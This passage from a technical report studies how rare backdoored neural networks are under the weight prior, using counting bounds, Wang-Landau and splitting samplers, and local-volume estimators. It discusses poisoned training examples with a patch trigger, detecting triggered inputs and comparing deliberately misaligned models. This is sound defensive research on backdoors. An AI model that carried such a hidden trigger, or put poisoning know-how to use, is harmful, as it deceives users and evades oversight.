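The spikes also require very large weights, because they must be narrow enough to avoid every other training example. With 10,000 examples and ordinary values for the other quantities in the theorem, M would have to be in the billions, which makes the weight distribution very different from those people use to initialize training.

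Memorization can take far fewer weights. In *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) study networks whose weights are all 0 or 1. They prove that a network can store which N₁ of N labels are flipped using about log₂ of (N choose N₁) weights, plus terms that grow more slowly with N. That is close to the minimum any method would need. For 100 flipped labels out of 10,000, the leading term is about 800 weights, or 8 per flipped label. Two further layers combine this network with one that computes the clean rule. The number of weights still rises with the number of flipped labels, so if the flipped examples share a trigger, detecting it should eventually take fewer weights than memorizing them.

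Madhow and Wang stress that their spikes are only a device for the proof, and that they don't expect random networks to contain them. They prove that if a random network fits n examples, m of which have wrong labels, then with high probability it disagrees with the clean rule on at most a fraction of order W(wD + m) log q / n of inputs. This bound would not rule out a backdoor, because triggered inputs can be such a small share of all inputs that a network satisfies the bound while giving the attacker's output on every one of them.

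### Why two lower bounds do not give a ratio

Each bound counts only networks built in one particular way, so the true prior masses could be larger by unknown and very different amounts. The difference between the bounds, 3,140 bits in the fully connected example, therefore doesn't measure how much less likely the backdoored function is than the clean one. For the two-input neuron in the section on counting, for example, valid lower bounds on the prior mass are 1% for the clean rule and 2% for the backdoored rule. Comparing those bounds would suggest that the backdoored rule is twice as likely as the clean rule, but it is actually about 2.5 times less likely.

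We can avoid this by comparing the weight settings directly. In the network with 16 weight values, some settings compute the clean rule and have a weight of zero from one particular hidden unit to the output. That unit's 785 incoming numbers can then take any values without affecting the output. If we set them to the detector's values and make the output weight large enough to overrule the other units, we get a backdoored network, provided one of the 16 values is that large. The backdoored function is therefore at most 3,140 bits less probable than the group of all such clean settings.

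This is the same number as before, but now it is a real limit on a ratio. It is probably very loose, since it still requires an exact zero for every irrelevant pixel, and it covers only clean networks with that unit switched off. It also doesn't give a minimum for how much less probable the backdoored function is than the clean one. For that we would need an upper bound on the backdoored function's prior mass, which the description-length argument provides only approximately.

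## Sampling rare networks with guided random walks

Independent draws rarely come close to a rare function. A guided random walk changes a network's weights in small steps and uses a score, such as the number of correct labels, to favor rare networks. Training also favors such networks, but a guided walk records how strongly it favored them, so its samples can still provide an estimate of their prior probability.

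### Splitting a small probability into steps

The simplest of these methods, splitting, turns a rare event into a series of nested events, each fairly probable given the one before. If S is the score and L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K are increasing levels, then

P(S ≥ L_K) = P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁) × … × P(S ≥ L_K | S ≥ L_{K−1}).

Twenty factors of one in ten multiply to 10⁻²⁰, or about 66 bits. At the speed assumed earlier, independent draws would take millions of years to find one such network.

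To estimate the factors, a computer draws 1,000 random networks and sets L₁ at the score that the best 100 reach. It discards the rest and copies the survivors until there are 1,000 again. It then makes many small random changes to each copy, undoing any change that takes the score below L₁. The copies drift apart and become a fresh sample of the networks above L₁, and the score that the best 100 of them reach becomes L₂. With 1,000 nearly independent networks at every level, the estimate after twenty levels has a standard error of about 42%, or 0.6 bits.

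The moves have to preserve the weight distribution. For normally distributed weights centered on zero, one such move multiplies every weight by 0.995 and adds a tenth of a fresh random draw from the same distribution. Adding noise without shrinking the weights would make them grow steadily, and the resulting estimate would be for a different prior.

*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats this method as adaptive sequential Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that move a population of samples through a series of distributions. In *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, Bae and Jeong (2026) applied another algorithm from this family to networks with about 2,500 weights. They started from trained networks and measured how much low-loss volume lies at each distance from them. Near the trained network, this volume shrank more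 when neighboring training examples had different labels. A patched zero labeled 7 and an ordinary zero would be such neighbors, but none of their datasets contained triggers.

For backdoors, the first levels would be based on the number of clean images labeled correctly, and later levels on the number of triggered images assigned to the target class. The product of the factors from the first levels is P(C), the probability that a network meets the clean accuracy threshold. The product of the factors from the later levels is P(B | C), the probability that such a network also has the backdoor.

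Counting the triggered images that a network assigns to the target class may not give enough intermediate levels. If a single detector controls the output, all the triggered images switch together, so few networks have an intermediate count. A smoother measure is the average gap on triggered images between the target class's score and the highest other score, which can rise gradually before any label changes.

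### The Wang-Landau algorithm

Unlike splitting, which moves only toward rarer networks, the Wang-Landau algorithm moves back and forth across a range of scores. It estimates the density of states, meaning how much of weight space gives each score. Wang and Landau developed it in *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm* for models of magnets, where the score is the energy. For a network, the score can be the number of errors E on a list of images.

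If we already knew the density g(E), we could run a random walk that visits each network with probability proportional to 1/g(E). Common error counts would have many networks with a low weight each, rare ones would have few networks with a high weight each, and the walk would spend equal time at every error count. We don't know g(E), so the algorithm starts with a guess and corrects it along the way:

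1. Set g(E) = 1 for every E, and set the update factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Propose a small change to the weights, such as flipping the signs of a few of them.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(old)/g(new)), where "old" and "new" are the error counts before and after it.
4. Multiply g by f at the walk's current error count, whether or not it moved, and add one to a histogram of visits.
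5. When the histogram is nearly flat, replace f with its square root, clear the histogram and continue. Wang and Landau call a histogram flat when every entry is at least 80% of the average.
6. Stop when f is extremely close to 1.

Suppose the current estimates are 10⁹ for networks with 300 errors and 10⁶ for networks with 290. The walk always accepts a move from 300 errors to 290, but it accepts the reverse move only once in a thousand tries. Without this rule, it would almost never stay at 290 errors, because nearly all random changes lead back to more common networks.

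Each time the walk visits an error count, step 4 makes that count less attractive, which pushes the walk toward error counts it has not yet visited. Large updates explore quickly but leave g imprecise, so later stages use smaller ones. Wang and Landau stopped when ln f fell below 10⁻⁸, which takes 27 square roots. In *Fast algorithm to calculate density of states*, the update instead shrinks in proportion to one over the elapsed time once the run is long enough.

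Wang and Landau tested the method on a 32-by-32 grid of magnetic spins, which has 2¹⁰²⁴ configurations and a density that others had calculated exactly. The average error in the logarithm of the density was 0.035%, which is about a third of a bit when the logarithm is 1,000 bits.

When each weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability, g(E) counts weight settings, so it is proportional to prior mass. Normally distributed weights need the shrink-and-add move described above, but the acceptance rule stays the same.

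### Exchanging networks between walkers

One walker can take far too long to cross a wide range of scores. Vogel, Li and colleagues (2013), in *A generic, hierarchical framework for massively parallel Wang-Landau sampling*, divide the range into overlapping windows, each with its own walkers, and let walkers in neighboring windows trade configurations. If walker i holds network X and walker j holds network Y, and both networks fall within both windows, they swap with probability

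min(1, [gᵢ(X) gⱼ(Y)] / [gᵢ(Y) gⱼ(X)]),

where gᵢ(X) is walker i's current estimate of the density at X's score. This technique is replica exchange. A network stuck in one part of weight space can leave through another window, and each walker has a smaller range to flatten. At the end, the researcher joins the separate pieces of g where they overlap.

Vogel and colleagues found that an overlap of about 75% worked well. For a simulated protein, a single walker did not converge within a year of processor time, but every parallel run finished within a month. In a model of fat molecules in water, they measured a density spanning more than 1,600 orders of magnitude, or about 5,300 bits. A backdoor penalty of a few hundred bits would therefore be within the method's numerical range, although networks may be harder to explore than molecules.

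### Densities measured in neural networks

Mele, Menichetti and colleagues used Wang-Landau sampling to find how many weight settings of a small binary-weight network give each number of training errors (*Density of states in neural networks*, 2024). On random inputs labeled by another network, the density was a bell curve centered on 50% errors. On handwritten zeros and ones, the density fell almost linearly on either side of the center. On artificial data with two well-separated classes, most weight settings got nearly every label right or nearly every label wrong, and flipping some of the labels moved the peak toward 50% errors.

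A density over training error alone cannot identify backdoors. A network with ten errors might have failed on ten triggered images or on ten ordinary ones, and both cases add to the same count. Separating these cases requires a joint density over two scores.

In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) measured a joint density over fit to the training data and accuracy on new data. The networks had six or eight units per layer, and their task was to separate the two arms of a spiral, given 40 training points. At the same training loss, networks sampled in proportion to volume averaged 83% to 87% accuracy on new points, while networks trained with Adam, a common form of gradient descent, averaged 71% to 78%.

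In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to four larger tasks. They replaced random proposals with molecular dynamics, which treats the weights as moving particles and uses gradients to push them. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so they used a smoothed version of it. At low training loss, the most common networks generally did as well as or better than networks trained with gradient descent. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it faded as the width approached 1,000 units.

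These results seem to contradict the guess-and-check experiments of Peleg and Hein, in which gradient descent did much better. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the amount of training data, since guess-and-check can handle only a few dozen images. They used Wang-Landau sampling with replica exchange to study training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), with equal numbers from each of the ten classes.

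Their three convolutional networks had 75,958, 76,282 and 151,862 weights, each equal to +1 or −1. Each proposal flipped three to nine weights, and the walk accepted about 40% of them. The researchers recorded the density of networks g(A, Q), where A is the number of correct training labels and Q is accuracy on 10,000 test images. Among networks with no training errors, the density fell so steeply on either side of its peak that a randomly sampled network would almost always have a test accuracy close to the peak.

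They compared that peak with networks trained by gradient descent on the full training set. Each entry below is the trained networks' average test accuracy minus the accuracy at the peak, in percentage points:

| Dataset and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
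| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

The gap shrinks with more data in every row except the deeper network on MNIST, where it rises from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. With SGD, the gap also rises slightly over that interval for the deeper network on MNIST, from 6.5 to 7.1 points, and for the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST. These increases may be noise, because the trained networks' accuracies varied by several points between runs.

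Even with 600 images, gradient descent was ahead in every case. The trend is toward Yang and colleagues' result, but reaching it requires extrapolating to larger datasets. The amount of data is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Zhang found the opposite ranking with only 40 training points, although 40 points may describe a two-dimensional spiral better than 600 images describe ten kinds of digit. The studies also differ in weight type and width.

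*The Grokked Illusion* (2026), a follow-up to Yang and colleagues' work, suggests that the two kinds of network may also respond differently to bad data. After memorizing noisy new examples, networks sampled by volume kept about 95% accuracy on an arithmetic task, while networks trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, dropped to about 75%. The noise had no trigger, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether either kind would learn a backdoor.

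### Replacing test accuracy with attack success

A researcher could adapt Pakman and colleagues' program to backdoors by replacing Q with T, the number of triggered images from other classes that the network assigns to the target class. The walk would then estimate g(A, T), the joint density of states over clean accuracy and attack success.

If the clean threshold is a correct labels and the attack threshold is t triggered images, then

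P(B | C) = [sum of g(A, T) over A ≥ a and T ≥ t] / [sum of g(A, T) over A ≥ a and every T].

If the sum in the denominator is 2⁸⁰ and the sum in the numerator is 2⁴⁵, the backdoor has a conditional probability of 2⁻³⁵. The same run gives this probability for every attack threshold, so it produces the whole curve recommended earlier.

With 300 triggered images in bins of ten, T has about 30 possible values. Pakman and colleagues tracked six values of A, from five training errors down to none, and about 100 bins of test accuracy. The backdoor version would need fewer bins, and each step would check 900 images instead of more than 10,000. Their runs with 300 and 600 training images took 274 to 645 hours, at about 1.5 million steps per hour for each walker, so faster steps would help a great deal. But the density might vary much more across T than it did across their narrow range of test accuracy,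 which would slow the walk.

Low clean accuracy is still a problem, as it was for guess-and-check. At the peak of the density, the base network that fit 600 MNIST images classified only 75% of new digits correctly. Computing A on several thousand images would allow a stricter clean threshold, though the walk would have to reach rarer networks.

Calculating the backdoor cost requires one more measurement, because a network with T = 0 might still label the triggered images incorrectly. Wang and Landau averaged the magnetization of the configurations they visited at each energy, and a researcher could average other properties of networks the same way. For each pair (A, T), the program would record the share of visited networks that label the triggered images correctly. Multiplying these shares by g gives the prior mass of the clean rule on the same scale as the backdoor's. The program could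 also record responses to other patches.

### Why the ratio needs no normalization

Wang-Landau sampling gives g only up to an unknown constant factor. Starting with g = 1,000 everywhere instead of g = 1 would leave every acceptance probability unchanged and make every final value a thousand times larger. In the example above, both sums would rise by about ten bits, but their difference would still be 35 bits.

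The walk also compares networks with and without the backdoor directly, which avoids subtracting one enormous logarithm from another.

Converting relative densities into absolute prior mass requires a known count. Wang and Landau used the fact that exactly two configurations of their magnets have the lowest energy. Mele and colleagues covered every possible number of errors, so their densities had to add up to the total number of weight settings, 2ᴺ for N binary weights. Pakman and colleagues could not use the total because they tracked only networks with at most five training errors. Their density shows how common these networks are compared with each other, but not how rare they are among all 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ settings of the base network.

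A second walk could fill this gap by estimating P(C). It would ignore the trigger and cover every value of A, from none correct to all correct. Multiplying P(C) by P(B | C) then gives the backdoor's absolute prior mass. This absolute value would probably be less precise than the ratio, because each boundary between windows adds some error.

### Regions the walk never reaches

A walk can produce a smooth, stable density and still miss most of the backdoored networks. Some networks might send triggered images to the target class because those images already lie close to a decision boundary, while others might contain a dedicated detector. A walk can reach the first kind gradually, by moving the boundary past one image after another. But a partly built detector may have no effect on T, in which case the walk gets no guidance toward completing one. If the walk finds only the first kind, it will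 underestimate the backdoor's probability.

Restricting the range can make this worse. Pakman and colleagues rejected any proposal that left the chosen range of accuracies, which is a valid way to estimate the density inside the range if the walk can reach all of it. But two groups of accurate backdoored networks might be connected only through networks with twenty clean errors, and a walk limited to five errors could not cross between them. Vogel and colleagues warn that overly narrow windows cause systematic errors by making some configurations unreachable. Exchanging networks with a walk in a wider window would make such crossings possible again. The range of T must also extend from zero to its maximum, because the most common clean networks are probably near one end and the backdoored ones are at the other.

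The separation between regions may depend on how hard the data are to fit. In *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025) studied networks with one hidden layer. The low-error region was spiky when the networks could barely fit their data, but flat, extended and easy to sample when they had many more weights than they needed. This is encouraging for networks with 76,000 weights and 600 images, but nobody has checked whether adding triggered labels breaks the region up.

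### Flat histograms and slow mixing

A flat histogram shows that the walk spent similar amounts of time at each score, but not that it visited all the different kinds of network there. Much of the flatness comes from the updates, which keep pushing the walk away from scores it has just visited. According to *Understanding and Improving the Wang-Landau Algorithm*, the histogram grows uniformly, with small fluctuations, once the walk has covered the whole range.

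In *Performance Limitations of Flat Histogram Methods and Optimality of Wang-Landau Sampling*, Dayal, Trebst and colleagues gave such a walk the exact density from the start and measured how long it took to travel from the lowest energy to the highest. In a simple magnet, the time grew as a power of the system's size. In a spin glass, a magnet whose spins have interactions that cannot all be satisfied at once, the time grew exponentially, and it differed by several orders of magnitude between samples of the same size. A better update schedule could not have fixed this, because the walk already had the exact density.

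A backdoor study should therefore report how many times each network traveled from T = 0 to the maximum and back. It also helps to run several independent walks, as Pakman and colleagues did for one of their networks, but the walks can give similar densities and still all miss the same region. A stronger test would start some walks from random networks and others from deliberately backdoored ones. If the two groups give different densities, at least one has not explored enough. Testing the method on tiny networks with exactly known prior masses would provide another check.

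### Binary weights

Networks with binary weights have a version of this problem. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes research on single-layer binary networks in which some solutions form large, dense clusters. These clusters contain only a minority of all solutions, but learning algorithms can reach them. A walk that flips a few weights at a time may also find the clusters more easily than the scattered majority. If clean and backdoored networks cluster to different degrees, the estimated ratio between them will be wrong.

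Binary weights also change how a network can implement a backdoor. The patch detector in the previous section used zero weights to ignore irrelevant inputs and one large output weight to override the other units. A network whose weights are all +1 or −1 would have to make the irrelevant inputs cancel out and use several units to override the rest, which probably makes the backdoor rarer than in an ordinary network.

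Pakman and colleagues caution that their networks differ from typical continuous-weight models. Yang and colleagues' molecular dynamics method handles continuous weights, but using it to study backdoors would require replacing T with a smoothed count of triggered images. They also confined the weights to a fixed range, which a study of the prior used in training would have to replace with the initialization distribution.

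## Estimating the volume around a trained backdoored network

Counting, guess-and-check and guided walks all have to find backdoored networks among random ones. Training produces backdoored networks easily, so another approach starts from a trained one, called the anchor, and measures how far its weights can move before its behavior changes. The anchor's local volume is the prior mass of the surrounding region in which behavior stays nearly the same. Measuring it requires no search, so the method works on networks with millions of weights. Scherlis and Belrose used it for their Pythia 31M figure.

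### Turning distances into a volume

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, introduced the basic estimator. They took the region to be all nearby weight settings with a training loss below 0.1, and measured its radius in 3,000 random directions. Scherlis and Belrose replaced the loss with the KL divergence from the anchor's own predictions, so the test needs inputs but no correct answers. The procedure for a network with N weights is:

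1. Pick a random direction u in the N-dimensional space of weights.
2. Move the weights away from the anchor along u and find the distance r(u) at which the average KL divergence reaches a tolerance ε, usually 0.01 nats.
3. Raise r(u) to the power N.
4. Repeat for many directions, average the results, and multiply by the volume of an N-dimensional ball of radius 1.

As a formula,

V = ω_N × average of r(u)ᴺ, where ω_N = π^(N/2) / Γ(1 + N/2).

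In two dimensions, ω₂ is π, so the formula gives πr², the area of a circle. Because the radius is raised to the power N, small differences in radius greatly change the volume. In a network with 270,000 weights, increasing the radius by 9% increases the volume by 10,000 orders of magnitude.

The search along each direction stops the first time the behavior changes too much. The region therefore contains only the weight settings that a straight line from the anchor can reach before that point. A region with this shape is called a star domain.

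Ordinary volume has a drawback: it can be infinite. The weights attached to pixels that are always blank, for example, can grow without limit. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each point by ρ, the probability density that initialization gives it:

P = Nω_N × average over u of ∫₀^r(u) ρ(θ₀ + su) sᴺ⁻¹ ds,

where θ₀ is the anchor and s is the distance from it. If ρ were 1 everywhere, the integral would be r(u)ᴺ/N and the formula would reduce to the previous one. With a normal distribution, P is the probability that random weights land in the region. The distribution is centered on zero, not on the anchor, so an anchor with larger weights has a smaller local volume even if its region has the same shape.

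### Why typical samples are too small

The estimator is correct on average, but nearly every sample can be far too small. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid with N axes, half of which extend 1 from the center and half 100. The product of these lengths is 100^(N/2) = 10ᴺ, so the volume is ω_N · 10ᴺ.

A random direction in many dimensions divides its squared length almost equally between the short axes and the long ones. The distance to the edge is then given by

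1/r² = ½ × 1/1² + ½ × 1/100²,

so r is about 1.41. The short axes determine the result almost entirely. Raising 1.41 to the power N gives 10^(0.15N), which is too small by 0.85N orders of magnitude. For a network with 4,810 weights, one of the sizes that Scherlis and Belrose tested, the shortfall is about 4,100 orders of magnitude.

The missing volume comes from directions that run almost exactly along the long axes, where the radius is about 71. A random direction has roughly a 1 in 10⁴¹⁰⁰ chance of being one of these, so taking more samples doesn't help. The spread of the samples doesn't reveal the problem either, because in this example they typically differ by only about 20 orders of magnitude. In real networks the samples vary much more, and Scherlis and Belrose found that the largest one almost entirely determines the average.

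Large overestimates, however, are very unlikely, because a quantity that is never negative has at most a 1 in 10ᵐ chance of exceeding its average by a factor of 10ᵐ. We can therefore treat the estimate as a lower limit on the local volume. If two estimates for the same anchor differ, the larger is almost certainly more accurate.

### Sampling the long directions more often

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the shortfall with importance sampling, which samples promising directions more often and then corrects for the uneven sampling. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P, called a preconditioner, to get a vector v = Pu that is stretched toward the directions in which the region is long. They measure the radius r along v and use rᴺ/|v|ᴺ in place of rᴺ. Dividing by |v|ᴺ keeps the estimator correct on average, provided P has determinant 1.

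In the ellipsoid example, the ideal P multiplies the long-axis components by 10 and the short-axis components by 1/10. Every sample then gives exactly 10ᴺ. A weaker preconditioner with factors of √10 and 1/√10 still falls short by 0.35N orders of magnitude, or about 1,700 for 4,810 weights.

For a real network, the natural choice of P comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how steeply the KL divergence rises in each direction. A full Hessian has N² entries, too many for a large network, so Scherlis and Belrose also tried using only its diagonal, a fast approximation of the diagonal, and the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer stores during training. On the 4,810-weight network, these three performed about equally well and much better than no preconditioner. The full Hessian hardly helped, which surprised them. They suggested that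 the directions that look flattest close to the anchor may not quite line up with the region's longest directions.

On larger networks, the Adam preconditioner raised the estimates several standard deviations above most of the uncorrected samples. The uncorrected estimates were therefore much too low, and the corrected ones could be too low as well. Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close the corrected estimates are to the true volume.

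### What the method has found in trained networks

The estimate of 1.2 billion bits for Pythia 31M is based on the model's predictions for 10,926 tokens of text. The model's local volume fell rapidly at the start of training and then more smoothly, so random weights became less and less likely to reproduce the model as it trained.

Two experiments are more relevant to backdoors because they compare a normal network with one that misbehaves. In one, Huang and colleagues trained networks on photographs of house numbers and rewarded some of them for errors on held-out data. A normal network and a failing one both labeled every training image correctly, but test accuracy was 97.1% for the normal network and 28.2% for the failing one. The regions around the normal networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those around the failing ones.

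Scherlis and Belrose repeated the comparison with ConvNeXt, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, and also found a smaller local volume for the network trained to fail on held-out data. The difference held even when they measured KL divergence on clean training images, which both networks classify correctly. It appeared only late in training. For roughly the first 30,000 steps, the network trained to fail had the larger local volume, probably because the extra loss term slowed its learning.

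None of these networks had a trigger, and the result may not carry over to backdoors. Huang and colleagues plotted the decision boundaries of a failing network on a two-dimensional problem and found that they ran very close to the training points. Some points sat in small regions surrounded by the other class, so a slight change in the weights would mislabel them. A backdoored network can avoid this fragility by keeping ordinary images far from any boundary and changing its answer only when the trigger appears.

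Later tests by EleutherAI, Scherlis and Belrose's own organization, were discouraging. The researchers compared aligned language models with deliberately misaligned ones and found that random noise in the weights changed the misaligned models' behavior slightly less, on average. They had expected the opposite, and local volume was a mediocre detector whether they took a larger or a smaller volume as the sign of misalignment. Adding noise to the models' internal activations did distinguish the two groups. The researchers also tried to identify anomalous inputs by computing a local volume for each one. This method scored 0.38 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative.

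In a separate study of inductive bias, EleutherAI measured local volumes around randomly initialized networks with five activation functions and various depths and weight sizes. The researchers did not find smaller local volumes in deeper networks with larger weights, even though Teney and colleagues had reported that such networks compute more complex functions, which should have smaller local volumes. They also trained networks on modular addition. The ReLU and GELU networks had similar local volumes, although more of the GELU networks learned to generalize. EleutherAI no longer plans further work on local volume.

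Clean and backdoored networks may still differ in volume, but these results suggest that any difference may be hard to detect and that local volume is not a reliable measure of how complex a network's behavior is.

### The effect of the training data

The size of the training set also affects the volume, and researchers running a backdoor experiment could easily mistake this effect for the trigger's. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different fractions of several image datasets and measured the volume of the region around each one where training loss stayed below 0.1. On MNIST, a network trained on only 60 images reached 67.5% test accuracy, compared with 97.7% for one trained on all 60,000. But when they calculated the loss on the 60 images alone, the less accurate network had the larger volume.

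They attribute this to the number of constraints. A network that fits 60,000 images must satisfy many requirements that 60 images don't impose, so fewer weight settings work. For image classification, the largest radius they measured shrank as a power of the number of training images, D. In their basic MNIST network, the radius was roughly proportional to D^(−0.18), so ten times as much data reduced it by about a third.

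This effect is large compared with the reduction in volume that a backdoor might plausibly cause. In a network with 100,000 weights that followed the same curve, adding 1% more training images would reduce the volume by about 260 bits. If a researcher added poisoned examples to one network's training set and nothing to the other's, they would count this reduction as part of the backdoor's effect.

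Wrong labels appear to shrink the volume further. Fan and colleagues added mislabeled images to sets of 6,000 MNIST and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Adding even about 3% mislabeled data noticeably shrank the volume, except in some CIFAR-10 runs with little mislabeling, and the reduction seemed larger than from adding the same amount of correctly labeled data. The mislabeled images had no common trigger. Poisoned examples that share a trigger should shrink the volume less, because detecting the trigger constrains fewer weights than memorizing each example.

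A smaller volume does not always mean worse generalization. When Fan and colleagues trained networks on modular arithmetic for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 500, the volume shrank and test accuracy rose sharply, while training loss barely changed.

### Matching a clean anchor with a backdoored one

A fair comparison would train anchors in pairs. Both networks in a pair would start from the same initial weights and train on the same images in the same order, including the triggered images, so that dataset size and exposure to the patch are equal. Only the labels on the triggered images would differ, with the attacker's output used for the backdoored anchor and the correct class for the clean one. A third network, trained with random labels on the triggered images, would serve as one of the control events described earlier.

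The anchors in a pair also need similar clean accuracy and training loss, because volume falls during training and a backdoored network may learn more slowly. If one takes more steps to reach the same loss, it makes sense to compare them both at equal loss and at equal steps. Twenty or more pairs with different starting weights would show how much the result varies by chance.

Scherlis and Belrose point out that a sophisticated preconditioner might suit one anchor better than the other, so they always report the uncorrected estimate too. A backdoor study should also report both estimates.

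A volume estimate should also include the size of each anchor's weights. Under a standard normal prior, increasing the sum of the squared weights by 1% lowers the density at the anchor by about 35 bits in a network with 4,810 weights of typical size for that prior. This effect is part of the prior mass, but reporting weight size separately helps distinguish backdoors that are rare because they need large weights from those that are rare because they need precisely adjusted weights.

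### Testing behavior on triggered inputs

If the KL test uses only ordinary inputs, the region around a backdoored anchor will include networks that have lost the backdoor. The region's volume then mostly measures how much of the weight space near the anchor contains networks that follow the clean rule on those inputs.

Networks without the backdoor could make up most of the region. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) argues that a stealthy backdoor has to use directions in weight space that are flat for clean data, because using directions that clean predictions depend on would noticeably reduce clean accuracy. A test on clean inputs would allow large weight changes in those flat directions, and these changes could remove the backdoor.

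Their evidence comes from a method for detecting triggered inputs. The method samples many weight settings around a backdoored network and records the loss on each input under each setting. The losses on clean inputs tend to rise and fall together, while the loss on a triggered input follows them less closely. Across four datasets and seven attacks on image classifiers, the method had an average defense score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. The detector's success fits their argument about flat directions, which they also checked directly in a toy model, but they did not measure any volumes.

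Adding a few triggered inputs to the test set may not be enough to exclude networks that lose the backdoor. Suppose the anchor is almost certain of the attacker's output on triggered inputs, and a network without the backdoor gives that output a probability of 0.7%. The KL divergence on each triggered input is then about 5 nats. If one test input in a thousand has the trigger, losing the backdoor completely adds only 0.005 nats to the average, which is within the usual tolerance of 0.01. If half the inputs have the trigger, a network can lose the backdoor on at most 0.4% of the triggered inputs and stay within the tolerance.

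A cleaner solution is to set separate tolerances for clean and triggered inputs and require the network to meet both. Measuring each anchor with and without the triggered inputs gives four volumes:

| Anchor | Inputs tested | Networks in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Keep the anchor's clean behavior |
| Clean | Clean and triggered | Also keep ignoring the trigger |
| Backdoored | Clean | Keep the anchor's clean behavior, with or without the backdoor |
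| Backdoored | Clean and triggered | Also keep the backdoor |

The local version of the backdoor cost is the log₂ ratio of the clean anchor's volume to the backdoored anchor's, with triggered inputs included in both. The other two volumes, measured on clean inputs alone, help explain this ratio. For each anchor, the drop in log₂ volume from adding triggered inputs is the number of bits needed to preserve its response to the trigger. If this drop is much larger for the backdoored anchor, the trigger detector is probably responsible. If the two anchors' volumes already differ on clean inputs alone, the poisoned examples have also changed how the network handles ordinary images.

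### A small difference between two huge numbers

The backdoor might add only tens or hundreds of bits, while the local volumes involve thousands even in tiny networks. The next table shows how accurately a researcher would have to measure the radii to detect a difference of 30 bits.

| Network | Weights | Change in every radius that equals 30 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 4,810 | 0.43% |
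| ConvNeXt | 3.4 million | 0.0006% |
| Pythia 31M | 31 million | 0.00007% |

The tolerance also has to be nearly the same for both anchors. Scherlis and Belrose found that local volume was roughly proportional to ε^(N/2). On the small digit classifier, a tolerance 1% larger for one anchor than for the other would therefore produce a false difference of about 35 bits.

Random error is manageable for a network of this size. In the ellipsoid example with 4,810 weights, the largest of 100 samples would typically vary by about 30 bits between runs. Repeating the measurement on many pairs of anchors would average out much of this variation.

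The shortfall is more serious because it can distort not only the two volumes but also the difference between them. Suppose the backdoor shortens ten of the ellipsoid's long axes from 100 to 1. The true volume falls by a factor of 100 for each axis, or about 66 bits in total. But a typical random direction already has half its squared length along short axes, so the ellipsoid's radius in that direction hardly changes, and the estimated volume falls by only about 14 bits.

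The error can also go the other way. If the backdoor shortens those ten axes from 100 to 0.1, the true volume falls by 30 orders of magnitude, but the estimate from a typical sample falls by about 350. Both estimates are still too low, but by different amounts, so subtracting their logarithms exaggerates the drop in log volume more than tenfold. A good preconditioner would correct these errors in an ellipsoid. For a real network, the best check is to use anchors small enough that counting gives the true prior mass.

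The 10,000 orders of magnitude that Huang and colleagues found are much easier to detect than 30 bits. Fan and colleagues point out that the numerical errors in their volume estimates don't matter when the differences between volumes are larger than the errors. If backdoored and clean networks turn out to differ by thousands of bits, the errors won't matter there either. Finding no visible difference would be much less informative, because the true difference could be zero or several hundred bits.

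### Many regions for one function

The local volume covers one region, but the prior mass of a function includes every weight setting that computes it. The 4,810-weight network could have 64 inputs, 64 hidden units and ten outputs, which gives exactly that many weights and biases. Reordering the hidden units along with their connections produces up to 64! (about 10⁸⁹) copies of such a network. If the copies' regions don't overlap, the total prior mass is 296 bits larger than the anchor's local volume.

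These copies would add the same 296 bits to a clean network and a backdoored one, so they cancel out of the ratio. Other alternatives may not cancel, such as different ways to detect the patch. A network could use one dedicated unit, or small contributions from twenty units that also recognize digits. Suppose each backdoored region is 40 bits smaller than a clean region, but there are 2²⁵ times as many of them. The total backdoored volume is then only 15 bits smaller than the clean volume, although comparing any backdoored anchor with a clean one would give 40 bits.

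Fan and colleagues found an exception on modular arithmetic and a two-dimensional spiral, where networks trained on less data sometimes had smaller volumes than networks trained on more. They suggest, by the same reasoning, that training found the small regions because there were many of them. The volumes also varied a lot between random seeds, so the differences may have been partly noise.

The KL test narrows the region further because it requires a network to reproduce the anchor's probabilities, not just its labels. A network that classifies digits equally well but with slightly less confidence may fall outside the region, even though it would pass the accuracy and attack success tests from earlier in the report. The local volume is therefore only a lower bound on the prior mass of backdoored networks, and a ratio of two local volumes has the same weakness as a ratio of the lower bounds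 from smaller networks.

Training many anchors would show whether their volumes vary, but not how many regions exist. Bae and Jeong used local entropy to measure the low-loss volume at each distance from a trained network. This measure includes solutions that a straight line from the network can't reach without passing through high-loss networks, but it still describes only the surroundings of one anchor.

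### How fast the volume shrinks

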